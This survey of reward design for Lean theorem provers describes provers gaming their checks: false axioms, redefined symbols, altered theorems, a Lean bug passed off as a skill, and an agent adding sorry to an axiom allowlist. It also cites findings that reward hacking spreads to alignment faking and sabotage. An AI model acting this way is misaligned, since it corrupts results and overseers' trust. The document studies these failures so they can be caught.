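In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even with no outside force. They too had worked on an easier problem first. Scientific American reports that their progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down, and that they verified this proof in Lean.

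Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the strategy of the November proof, which constructs an approximate solution numerically and then proves rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby. This decomposition is natural, and it provides a numerical measure of progress that Fermat's Last Theorem lacked, because the error in the approximate solution shrinks as the work goes well. In principle, a trainer could reward reductions in that error. Tao reports that the proof has a Lean formalization and that its authors used AI heavily, but does not say whether formal lemmas guided the search or earned any reward.

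Tao also describes an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge generated with an internal AI model. The proof exists only in Lean, with no accompanying informal argument, and mathematicians are now trying to extract its strategy. A proof of that size must contain many lemmas, but Tao does not say whether the model discovered the argument by proving them or planned it informally, with only the formal result released.

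### Which order works better

One reading of this record is that formal subgoals are the way to scale. An error in a long informal argument can go unnoticed for months. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took a year to repair. Thousands of agents exchanging informal results could spread such an error quickly, but a shared pool of Lean-checked lemmas would keep it out. The Fermat formalization supports this reading because the agents failed to coordinate until they had a common graph of formal statements.

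The other reading is that informal reasoning should come first and Lean afterwards. Exploring an open problem means dropping most ideas, and formalizing each one would require definitions and details that nobody will need again. Wiles repaired the gap with an approach he had earlier discarded, so even a good record of checked progress might have led away from the solution. For Navier–Stokes, formalization took only 17 of about 105 hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October came with formal proofs, so a model can evidently produce a lot of new mathematics that has no published formal version.

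The documented cases support starting with informal reasoning when looking for new proofs. The strongest evidence for formal subgoals is the Fermat formalization, which had a known proof to follow. But the 2026 announcements describe successful runs and give very little detail about how the models were trained. Some of a model's skill at informal mathematics could come from earlier rewards for Lean proofs, including proofs of lemmas, and readers could not tell from these accounts.

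The choice between the two orders may also matter less as formalization gets faster. Quanta Magazine reports that by November, Anthropic could redo the 11-day Fermat formalization in 30 hours. Anthropic says that many of Claude's recent results were formalized in parallel with their proofs, and that Claude appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. A lemma checked for this purpose helps the prover decide whether an idea is right and need not earn any reward, so the prover has no reason to prove 20 easy ones.

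## Lemmas that are true but worthless

Premise 3 was that a proved lemma bears on the target theorem. Lean cannot check this, because its verdict on a proof does not depend on what anyone wants the lemma for. Take this target, which has a sensible plan:

```lean
theorem target (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h₁ : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  have h₂ : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

The theorem is that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every integer n. It factors as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers, so one factor is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. Divisibility by 3 and divisibility by 2 are separate lemmas, each a real step in the proof, and `omega` combines them.

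### Eight ways to add nothing

The lemmas in the next file are all true, and a sound kernel will accept correct proofs of them, but none of them makes the target easier to prove.

```lean
-- trivial: one automatic command proves it
lemma trivial_fact (n : ℤ) : n + 0 = n := by simp

-- unused: a real theorem about something else
lemma unused (k : ℕ) : ∃ p, k ≤ p ∧ p.Prime :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes k

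-- vacuous: no square leaves remainder 2 on division by 4
lemma vacuous (n : ℤ) (h : n^2 % 4 = 2) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry

-- restated goal: the target with n renamed
lemma restated (m : ℤ) : 6 ∣ m^3 - m := by sorry

-- wrapper: the target under a new name
def Good (n : ℤ) : Prop := 6 ∣ n^3 - n
lemma wrapped (n : ℤ) : Good n := by sorry

-- lopsided split: all the difficulty is in the second part
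lemma zero_case : 6 ∣ (0:ℤ)^3 - 0 := by norm_num
lemma other_cases (n : ℤ) (h : n ≠ 0) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
```

The other two kinds inflate the number of lemmas. Once h₁ has a proof, a model can also prove that 2 divides n³ + n, n³ + 3n, n³ + 5n and so on indefinitely. These near-duplicates are different statements, and each takes one call to `omega`. The model can also replace h₁ with ten lemmas, one for each possible remainder when n is divided by 10. Two cases (n even and n odd) would be enough, but the model could produce a thousand lemmas by dividing by 1,000 instead.

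| Worthless lemma | Natural filter | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Try Lean's automatic tactics on it | An easy fact just beyond their reach |
| Unused | Require the proof to cite it | A fact that the proof cites for show |
| Vacuous | Try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses | A contradiction that is hard to find |
| Restated goal | Compare it with the target | A version that takes a short proof to recognise |
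| Wrapper | Unfold definitions, then compare | An equivalent property with a different definition |
| Lopsided split | Judge the split by its hardest part | A hard lemma that looks easy |
| Near-duplicate | Discard what follows automatically from earlier lemmas | A variation that takes two steps |
| Needless split | Charge for each extra lemma | A split whose reward exceeds the charge |

Some of these filters also remove good lemmas. The charge for extra lemmas falls on honest case analysis too. The filter for vacuous lemmas would do more damage, because proofs by contradiction are full of them. Ribet's theorem about Frey's curve is vacuous, along with every other lemma about that curve, because Fermat's equation has no solutions to build it from. A perfect vacuity filter would have rejected the decisive step towards Fermat's Last Theorem. (A real one would have let it pass in 1986, since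 finding the contradiction meant proving the theorem.)

### What counts as trivial

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a triviality filter for Lean statements, part of a system for checking whether theorems are new. The filter tries six automatic tactics in turn, with ten seconds for each of the first five and 30 for the last, `aesop`, which searches more widely. On 22 test statements with a clear expected answer, it made no mistakes. For example, it flagged 2 + 2 = 4 as trivial and passed the formula for the sum of the first n odd numbers, which needs induction.

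But the verdicts depended on details that have little to do with mathematics. The tactic `norm_num`, which is meant for numerical calculation, has a shortcut that proves √2 irrational, so Porto switches it off for any statement containing the word "Irrational". In an early run, the tactic `tauto` proved that a connected graph without cycles is a tree, because the formal definition of a tree joined those two properties with "and". A later formal version of the same theorem passed the filter. So did the statement that n is even exactly when 2 divides n, which is hardly more than a definition. Porto concludes that triviality is a property of a formal statement together with a tactic and a time limit, not of the theorem itself. A trainer who upgrades Lean's automation therefore changes which lemmas earn credit.

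The filter can also discard a key idea. In the example above, the key step is the identity n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which the tactic `ring` proves at once. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps. The conjecture had been open since 1939, but a symbolic calculation can check the counterexample in seconds, so a filter of this kind might well discard it as trivial.

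Even so, builders of lemma collections use such filters. Porto reports that *LeanConjecturer* (2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from library files and kept the 3,776 that were well formed and that simple automation could neither find in mathlib nor prove. *MathlibLemma* (2026), which generates lemmas that mathlib lacks, first has a language model judge the candidates. `aesop` then proved 289 of the statements the model had accepted, which left 4,028, so about 7% of the accepted statements were trivial by this test.

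### ProD-RL's two filters

In ProD-RL, Dong and colleagues discard a conditional proof if any lemma in it directly implies the theorem, and remove a lemma if the proof still works without it.

The first filter rejects the restated goal, and the second rejects the unused lemma. The lopsided split passes both, because `other_cases` does not imply the target by itself and the proof fails without `zero_case`. The ten-way split also passes both, because leaving out any of its lemmas leaves a remainder uncovered.

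The second filter asks only whether this particular proof needs the lemma, and a model can write a proof that does:

```lean
theorem small (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ≤ n) : 2 ≤ n := by
  have h₁ : 2 ≤ 3 := by norm_num
  exact le_trans h₁ h
```

The last line of the proof fails without h₁, so the filter keeps the lemma, even though `omega` alone would prove the theorem. A stricter filter could search for a proof that avoids the lemma. That would take more computation, and if the search failed, the lemma might still be unnecessary.

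### ImProver 2's count of lemmas

A more elaborate set of checks comes from work on tidying up finished proofs. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite Lean proofs so that they score better on a chosen measure. One of the measures, modularity, is the number of separate lemmas inside a proof. A model that trains on this number could raise it with worthless lemmas, so a lemma counts only if it passes three checks:

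- **It is new.** The program reduces each statement to a standard form, with definitions unfolded and the names of variables and the order of hypotheses ignored. It drops a lemma whose form matches an earlier goal or the goal that the lemma was meant to help with.
- **Its proof has more than two steps.** This excludes lemmas that a single automatic tactic proves.
- **Something that counts uses it.** Either the main proof uses the lemma, or another lemma that itself counts does.

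The first check catches both `restated` and `wrapped`, since unfolding `Good` gives back the target. It would miss the lemma that 6 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1), which also restates the target, because Lean requires a short algebraic proof that the two expressions are equal.

The rule about use looks circular, since it defines what counts in terms of what counts. To avoid this, the program starts with an empty set and adds lemmas in rounds until nothing changes, which gives the smallest set that satisfies the rule (a least fixed point). Suppose a proof of the target contains five lemmas:

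| Lemma | Statement | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 divides n³ − n | Main proof |
| B | 3 divides n³ − n | Main proof |
| C | n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) | Proofs of A and B |
| D | n² ≥ 0 | Proof of E |
| E | n² + 1 > 0 | Nowhere |

In the first round the set is empty, so a lemma qualifies only if the main proof uses it directly, and A and B enter. C enters in the second round because A and B use it. The third round adds nothing, so the count is 3. D and E stay out because only E uses D and nothing uses E. A simpler rule that accepted any use anywhere would have counted D. Starting from the empty set would also exclude two lemmas that cited each other, although Lean already rejects such circular proofs.

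This calculation ignored the minimum size. `ring` proves C, the factorisation that makes the proof work, in one step, so C would fail the size check and receive no credit, leaving a final count of 2.

A minimum size also rewards padding. A model can stretch the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 over several steps by going through 3 + 1. Ahuja and colleagues give a similar example, a rewritten proof that the modal logic KD is no stronger than the modal logic KDB. The short human proof applied a library theorem that reduces the problem to showing that the axioms of KD are among those of KDB. ImProver 2 instead produced two lemmas. One is the claim about the axioms. The other restates the library theorem for these two systems, and its proof uses three commands where one would be enough. In the proof tree that Ahuja and colleagues draw for a similar theorem, both lemmas count.

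Training raised the average gain in modularity from 0.003 to 0.143 lemmas per theorem, counting the best of 16 rewrites each time. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that some debatable splits pass their checks and that they did not ask library maintainers whether the new proofs were better.

### When there is no finished proof

ImProver 2 starts from proofs Lean has already accepted, but a trainer who wants partial credit must score failed attempts. If an attempt has no main proof, no lemma enters the set in the first round, so the count is zero however good the lemmas are. The rule then gives the same sparse signal as a reward for complete proofs.

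ProD-RL gets further, because a conditional proof shows how its lemmas combine before anyone has proved them all. But such a plan can also use a lemma whose proof gives no useful information about the target. A plan built on `zero_case` and `other_cases` uses both, and a model can prove `zero_case` immediately, but only a proof of `other_cases` would be informative. If the derivation of the target from the lemmas is broken, their use can't be tested at all. ProD-RL proved the lemma about shortest paths in graphs during a failed attempt, and no check on that attempt could have shown whether the lemma was valuable or useless.

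### Why logic cannot measure usefulness

It is tempting to ask whether a lemma implies the target, or the target implies the lemma. But in ordinary logic a true statement follows from anything:

```lean
example (T L : Prop) (hL : L) : T → L := fun _ => hL
```

If L is true, then any statement T implies L, and if T is also true, L implies T. The infinitude of primes and the fact that 6 divides n³ − n therefore imply each other, though neither helps to prove the other. A lemma's value lies in how much work it saves, which varies by prover.

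Suppose a prover succeeds at a target once in 1,000 attempts. One can compare the expected number of attempts with and without a lemma, including the attempts needed to prove the lemma itself:

| Lemma | Attempts to prove it | Attempts at the target with its help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A trivial fact | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| The goal restated | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
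| A useful lemma | 10 | 100 | 110 |

This measure handles both extremes correctly, since a trivial fact doesn't help the prover and a restated goal takes as much work to prove as it saves. A near-duplicate saves nothing once the prover has the original. But estimating a success rate of 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of attempts, and the measure can't be estimated on a problem the prover never solves, with or without the lemma. The probability of finishing a proof, the better potential in the discussion of reward shaping, has the same drawback.

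Counting how often later proofs cite a lemma is much easier, but it rewards trivial lemmas over important ones. Porto cites an analysis of mathlib in which the second most cited result, with 69,580 citations, was that everything equals itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a central result about remainders, was not in the top hundred.

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) proposed that provers look for conjectures likely to help with a chosen target but not too hard for the current prover, and that a rival prover set each conjecture's value. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) instead measures the value of a whole set of training theorems by its diversity. A lemma's value then depends on the other theorems in the set, so a tenth near-duplicate would add little.

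### Conjectures that are barely provable

Self-play provers, which generate their own practice problems and then try to solve them, use simpler measures. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) give a model a known theorem and a lemma from its proof, and ask for a related conjecture. The model then makes 32 attempts to prove it. A conjecture goes into the training data for proposing further conjectures only if one to eight attempts succeed and a successful proof uses the original lemma. Dong and Ma also drop the 20% of conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements, because a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. They weight the rest so that the mix of topics resembles that of the theorems still unproved.

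The limit of eight successes excludes most trivial lemmas, and the minimum of one excludes restatements of theorems the model cannot prove. The practice was evidently useful, since STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of competition-style problems, compared with a previous best of 13.2%. At one checkpoint in a separate Isabelle run, the model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures, but only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded.

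None of the conditions tests whether a conjecture helps prove an unproved theorem, and some of the results are odd. The model started from the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 and conjectured that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 on division by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is a weaker version of the theorem. Dong and Ma call it unusual and not tight, though they think it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. *LeanConjecturer* notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster on particular topics even though the starting theorems are varied.

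### A conjecturer that learned to game its reward

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the clearest observed case of a model earning reward with worthless statements in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave one copy of the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, the Conjecturer, a theorem that a second copy, the Solver, had not yet proved, and asked for a simpler lemma that would help to prove it. The Solver made eight attempts at each lemma and each target theorem. The Conjecturer's reward was the product of two scores. The first was high for lemmas that the Solver rarely proved, and zero for the easiest 30% and for those it never proved. For the second, a third copy, the Guide, rated how relevant and how cleanly stated the lemma was.

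Without the Guide's score, the Conjecturer learned to write long conclusions of many clauses joined by "or". These score high for difficulty but contain little mathematics. The high score is probably because such a conclusion is true if any one clause is, and the Solver has to find the right one.

| | With the Guide | Without the Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas with an "or" in the conclusion | Under about 10%, as in the target problems | Over 80% |
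| Length of conclusions | Similar to the target problems | Nearly ten times as long |
| Solvable lemmas per round | Fewer | Far more |
| Estimated share of targets solved in the long run | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The version without the Guide produced more lemmas that Lean could certify but solved fewer of the targets. The last row comes from curves fitted to the training runs, and the estimates shift by about 1.1 points when the curves are refitted to part of the data, so that gap is small. But the version with the Guide was also ahead at every point during training. Despite its degenerate lemmas, the version without the Guide still clearly beat reinforcement learning on the targets alone. A version that had no Guide and whose Conjecturer never saw the targets did no better than that baseline. Its Conjecturer wrote plenty of suitably difficult problems, but practice on them did not help with the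 targets.

The Guide gives up to 5 points for relevance, 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no redundant hypotheses. A conclusion with several unrelated clauses scores zero overall. A neatly stated lemma unrelated to the target still gets 4 points out of 8. A restated goal gets 3, but its product is zero because the Solver cannot prove it. Bailey and colleagues do not report that the Conjecturer exploited the 4 points. They wrote the rubric after a long trial run, adding penalties for the flaws they saw, and the Guide itself did not learn. They expect harder problems to need a Guide trained on evidence such as which lemmas were soon followed by a solution of their target.

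### What provers have been seen to do

Models produce worthless lemmas even when they aren't rewarded for them. The restated goals in the Olympiad sketch and in *LEAP*, and the proof that established three facts three times each, all came from systems that gave no reward for individual lemmas. When Porto asked a language model for an original theorem about even numbers, it produced one that `aesop` proved immediately. These weaknesses matter for training because reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally.

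There is much less evidence that models learn such behaviour because it is rewarded. The Conjecturer in Bailey and colleagues' experiment did learn it, but it was rewarded for posing problems, not for proving lemmas on the way to a theorem. ImProver 2's redundant lemma came from a model trained to increase the number of lemmas, but one example does not show how common such lemmas are. None of these studies reports a prover that learned to collect a bonus per lemma by writing 20 easy ones, to add contradictory hypotheses, or to build islands of lemmas like D and E, so these remain predictions based on how the rewards are calculated.

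The lack of reports is only weakly reassuring, because few people have trained models with such rewards for long. Bailey and colleagues say they saw the Conjecturer degenerate only because they trained for much longer than earlier studies did. It began producing large numbers of "or" statements at around four million generated attempts.

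## Axioms, placeholders and altered theorems

Several provers have learned to pass Lean's check without proving the theorem they were given. These cases violate premise 2, that Lean checked the lemma as it was set and in its original context. In most of them, the kernel worked correctly, but the file it checked was no longer the one the trainer intended.

### Citing a lemma before anyone has proved it

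To earn credit for a plan, a model has to show that its unproved lemmas imply the target. The file must therefore contain unproved statements that a proof can cite, which are not allowed in a finished proof.

The usual method is to write each lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, points out that this adds the statement to Lean's environment as an axiom that later proofs can use. If a benchmark file states the target theorem this way, a prover can "prove" a copy of it by citing the original.

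The same thing can happen between lemmas. Suppose a plan contains lemmas A and B, and the trainer checks the proof of each in a file where the other still has a placeholder. A model could derive A from B and B from A. Neither proof contains `sorry`, and Lean attaches its warning only to the statement that does, so a trainer who looked at each proof alone would give credit for two lemmas that nobody has proved. Putting the lemmas in order prevents this. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026), a proof may cite only lemmas that the system has already proved.

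Running `#print axioms` on A would reveal the problem, because the list would include `sorryAx`. But `sorryAx` also appears when a plan cites its unproved lemmas legitimately, and the listing doesn't record which lemma it came from. Two other ways of stating an unproved lemma keep better accounts:

| How the file states the lemma | What the listing adds for a proof that cites it | Remaining risk |
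|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a placeholder | `sorryAx`, whichever lemma it is | Permitted and forbidden uses look the same |
| An axiom | The lemma's name | The model declares further axioms |
| A hypothesis of the target | Nothing | The model adds further hypotheses |

With hypotheses, the plan from the previous section for showing that 6 divides n³ − n becomes a complete theorem:

```lean
theorem six_if (n : ℤ)
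    (h₁ : 2 ∣ n^3 - n) (h₂ : 3 ∣ n^3 - n) :
    6 ∣ n^3 - n := by omega
```

If a theorem states an unproved premise as an explicit hypothesis, Lean can check it without any placeholder. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large formal proof in quantum complexity theory whose developers made this change to a premise partway through. The paper notes that an axiom listing cannot detect such hypotheses, so somebody also has to read the theorem statement.

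After LongCat's prover proves a lemma, the system puts the statement back into the model's context as an axiom and omits the proof, which saves enough memory for projects with thousands of lines. The prompt allows the model to cite these axioms but forbids it to add any. A checker for such a system therefore can't reject every file that contains an axiom. It needs its own record of which axioms the system supplied, and the final proof must replace them all.

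Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry` for statements that nothing should cite. Lean checks that a statement marked with this keyword is well formed but doesn't add it to the environment, so no proof can use it. This suits the target theorem of a benchmark problem, but not the lemmas of a plan, which the derivation of the target has to cite.

Some benchmarks contain axioms before any model attempts them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran an automatic check for axioms and placeholders used as proofs on 13 versions of the five benchmarks. All 199 findings were in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems Ren and colleagues released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A finding is a weakness in the file and does not show that any prover used it.

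### A model that edited the context

The clearest evidence from training comes from LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model that writes helper lemmas above the target theorem, proves the target from them, and then proves the lemmas. It solved 28.9% of PutnamBench this way, compared with 10.4% when it wrote whole proofs. Both results used Lean's feedback and a total of 32 attempts per problem.

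A model that writes helper lemmas must be able to edit the file around the theorem. During reinforcement learning, the LongCat team checked that Lean compiled the file and that the target theorem kept its original wording, but the model could change everything else. The pass rate jumped at around the 80th training step, and the team found that the model had learned to cheat.

They sorted its methods into nine patterns and illustrated them with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. The problem concerns a set of positive integers that contains every positive divisor of certain numbers. In one pattern, the file redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other. The theorem's wording is unchanged, but it can now be proved in a few lines. Other patterns use a false axiom, a contradictory assumption declared outside the theorem, or an instruction that makes Lean stop processing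 the file before the theorem.

An axiom listing would expose some of these tricks but not others:

| What the file does | What Lean has checked | Axiom listing |
|---|---|---|
| Declares a false axiom | A valid proof from that axiom | Names the axiom |
| Replaces the theorem with a trivial one of the same name | A valid proof of the trivial theorem | Clean |
| Redefines a symbol in the theorem | A valid proof of a different theorem | Clean |
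| Adds a contradictory assumption from outside | A valid proof of a vacuous theorem | Clean |
| Stops Lean early | Nothing about the target | No theorem to list |

The three clean rows involve only premise 2. In each, Lean correctly accepts a proof that uses only standard axioms, but the theorem is not the one the trainer set.

To catch them, the team wrote a program that converts Lean files into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code rather than its wording. The program compares the original problem with the submitted file and inspects whatever the model has added. The team then returned to step 80 and resumed training with this check in the reward. Later they had the cheating model and the repaired one each write proofs for 1,024 training problems, and applied the checks one after another:

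| Checks passed | Cheating model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target's wording is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax-tree inspection also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The check on wording removed only four of the cheating model's files. The syntax-tree inspection removed another 713, about 71% of the remainder. The cheating model also produced far fewer acceptable proofs than the repaired one, although both had started from the same point about 20 steps earlier. The cheating therefore seems to have displaced real proofs as well as inflating the score.

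The change was fast partly because the team trained with a variant of GRPO, which gives a large advantage to a lone success in a group of failures. A trick like a false axiom also works on almost any theorem, whereas a genuine idea helps with only a few related ones, so every group that contains the trick pushes the parameters in the same direction.

The repair was incomplete, at least by the team's own measure. The inspection program still rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 files, or 29%. Some of these may be legitimate proofs that used a forbidden construction, because the program checks only the form of a file, not whether the construction did any harm. It could also miss a trick that nobody has catalogued. A more direct method is to have Lean translate the original and submitted statements into its core language and compare the results, as the Lean community's comparator tool does.

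### Provers that change the theorem

In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured a simpler form of cheating over several rounds of training. Provers that reason at length before answering sometimes rewrite the theorem they were given and prove the easier version. In the GAR system, one model combines two known problems into a harder one, another translates the new problem into Lean, and a prover makes 16 attempts at it.

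Wang and colleagues trained one version of the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 model without penalizing it for altering theorems. The share of theorems it altered in at least one attempt rose from 43% at the start to 48%, 60%, 72% and then 74% at the fourth step. With a penalty, the share stayed below 40%.

These figures are the percentage of theorems that the prover altered in at least one of 16 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of altering the theorem, a chance of about 3% would produce the 43% at the start, and about 8% would produce the later 74%. The increase is still a bad sign, but it does not mean that the prover altered the theorem in three quarters of its proofs.

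The penalty is mild by design. Wang and colleagues worried that a strict ban would discourage the model from correcting its own mistakes, so an altered theorem costs the prover half the reward for a proof. The model that writes the problems is also penalised. Its reward is

(1 − p) × (1 − m)

where p is the prover's pass rate on the problem and m is the share of proofs that alter the statement. The reward is zero if the prover never succeeds.

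GRPO weakens the prover's penalty because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose failures earn 0, and a group of 16 contains one proof of an altered theorem and 15 failures. The altered proof gets an advantage of about +3.9 whether it earns 1 or 0.5. If one of the failures is replaced by a correct proof of the original theorem that earns 1, an altered proof that earns 0.5 still gets about +1.5. Wang and colleagues discard theorems with no correct proof, which would remove the first kind of group if they do not count altered proofs as correct at that stage. Giving altered theorems a reward of 0 would avoid the problem, but it might reduce self-correction, as they feared.

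### The bug behind DeepSeek's "skill"

The small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model found a weakness in Lean itself. Ren and colleagues presented the model's 13 extra PutnamBench solutions in the first version of their paper, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used two library results about the sizes of sets, which never appeared in the large model's proofs, and took this to be a useful technique.

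It set off the front-end bug mentioned earlier. The command `apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that would prove the current goal. If it finds none, it fills the gap with a placeholder so that Lean can check the rest of the file, and Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that a second, unrelated error could make Lean stop before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. The results about set sizes produced that error, and the file then appeared to have compiled successfully.

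One example they reproduce is from the 2005 Putnam competition. The task is to prove that in an n × n table of 1s and −1s with a special property, any a × b block of 1s satisfies ab ≤ n. The model's proof unpacks the hypotheses and then calls `apply?` on the goal ab ≤ n, without giving any argument for the inequality.

In May 2025, Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one on miniF2F and two among the small model's PutnamBench solutions. Rute also noted that Ren and colleagues seemed to have checked their proofs only through an interface that reports Lean's messages. It is not known how many of the small model's 13 extra solutions were false.

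The original results contained a hint of the problem. DeepSeek's models can write out their reasoning before a proof or go straight to the Lean code, and reasoning first almost always helps. On PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts, the large model solved 49 problems with reasoning and 16 without, but the small model solved 11 with reasoning and 23 without.

Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. But the fix does not change models that have already learned the trick, and researchers often keep using old versions of Lean so that their results stay comparable.

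### What audits of finished proofs have found

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) encountered the same bug in a tree search. Their program proposes subgoals in ordinary language, has a prover write complete Lean proofs based on them, and spends more attempts on the branches whose proofs compile. They ran it with three provers on four benchmarks, then added an axiom listing to every proof that compiled.

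All the false passes came from the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench. The proofs had compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`, but the listing showed that they depended on `sorryAx`.

| Method and attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | False | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
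| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Raising the number of whole-proof attempts from 32 to 128 added five apparent solutions, but only one of them was real. The tree search produced more false proofs and more real ones, and with 128 attempts the false share was similar for both methods, at about 43% and 44%. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search, but it treated compilation as success, so a false proof would have drawn further attempts to its branch.

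Vamshi and Yang ran their audit on Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug, and found no false passes from the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Even the DeepSeek model never succeeded with the trick on the two physics benchmarks. This suggests that Ammanamanchi and colleagues go too far in warning that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". A loophole is dangerous once a model has stumbled on it often enough for training to reinforce it, and many models may never do so.

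Another audit found no such problems. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu ran a kernel-level axiom check on 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`, and none used an unexpected axiom apart from those that come with running compiled code.

This seems to contradict the known false proofs, but the axiom check covered no PutnamBench proofs, so it could not have found the false ones there. It is harder to explain why the check did not find the false miniF2F proof, which was among DeepSeek's published solutions in May 2025, when Rute and GasStationManager (2025) discussed it. A difference in Lean versions is not a good explanation, because ProofGate checked each prover's proofs against the library version that the prover had used, and listing a proof's axioms should expose a hidden placeholder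 even in a version with the bug.

The most likely explanation is that the proof was no longer in the collection. Ren and colleagues reported 222 solutions on the validation problems and 217 on the test problems, for a total of 439, one more than ProofGate checked. They may have withdrawn the false proof, which would explain the difference, but nobody has confirmed this.

Published proofs are also a favourable sample, because developers choose what to release and often fix their checks first, as the LongCat team did. ProofGate's clean result therefore supports the published miniF2F scores of these two provers, but it is little evidence of how often models cheat during training, when an undetected false proof changes the model's parameters. Some developers release no proofs to audit. Yang and colleagues found that the files published as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contained only the problem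 statements, with `sorry` in place of proofs.

### Trusting compiled code

Eleven of the Kimina proofs failed ProofGate's stricter standard because they used `native_decide`. This tactic proves statements that a computation can settle, such as that a given large number is prime. The tactic `decide` has the kernel do the computation in Lean's core language, which can be very slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the computation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer.

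The kernel cannot check that answer, so Lean records it through an additional axiom. LeanParanoia's entry on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, shows this proof-checking tool rejecting an example because it depends on `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. A proof that uses these axioms depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel. It also depends on any faster code that someone has attached to replace a function, and that code may not compute the same thing as the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that bugs in both the compiler and replacement code have led to proofs of False.

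Most uses of `native_decide` are probably harmless. One of LongCat's example sketches uses it to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. But allowing the tactic in training gives a model an incentive to find compiler bugs. If a trainer rejects it, some correct proofs like this one would be lost, though the model could soon learn to use another tactic.

Heavy computations are harder to check without compiled code. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) describes a search through the numbers up to 100 trillion. Its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, but the kernel had to check the computation in 3,524 pieces. Repeating that work after every change would be too much for the project's automatic checks, so they rely on stored axiom listings for those pieces.

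Audits of this kind also work only if the model can't edit them. In the quantum complexity project, an automatic check compared the axioms behind each major theorem with an approved list. When the check failed during a repair session, an AI agent added `sorry` to the list, and the check passed. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the project restored the list and proved the missing lemma. The project's account records no other case of an agent loosening such a list.

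### Does learned cheating spread?

So far the harm has been false scores and wasted training, but a study from Anthropic suggests it could go further. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked.

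Two of the methods closely resemble LongCat's patterns. One ended the program with a success signal before the tests could fail, much as a Lean file can stop before the theorem. The other returned an object that counted as equal to anything, like a relation that holds between all numbers.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to be aligned while reasoning about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

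*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found a similar effect with supervised fine-tuning. Its training examples showed an assistant gaming the evaluation of small, harmless tasks such as writing a poem. GPT-4.1 learned to game evaluations and also became more likely to give harmful advice and to try to avoid being shut down.

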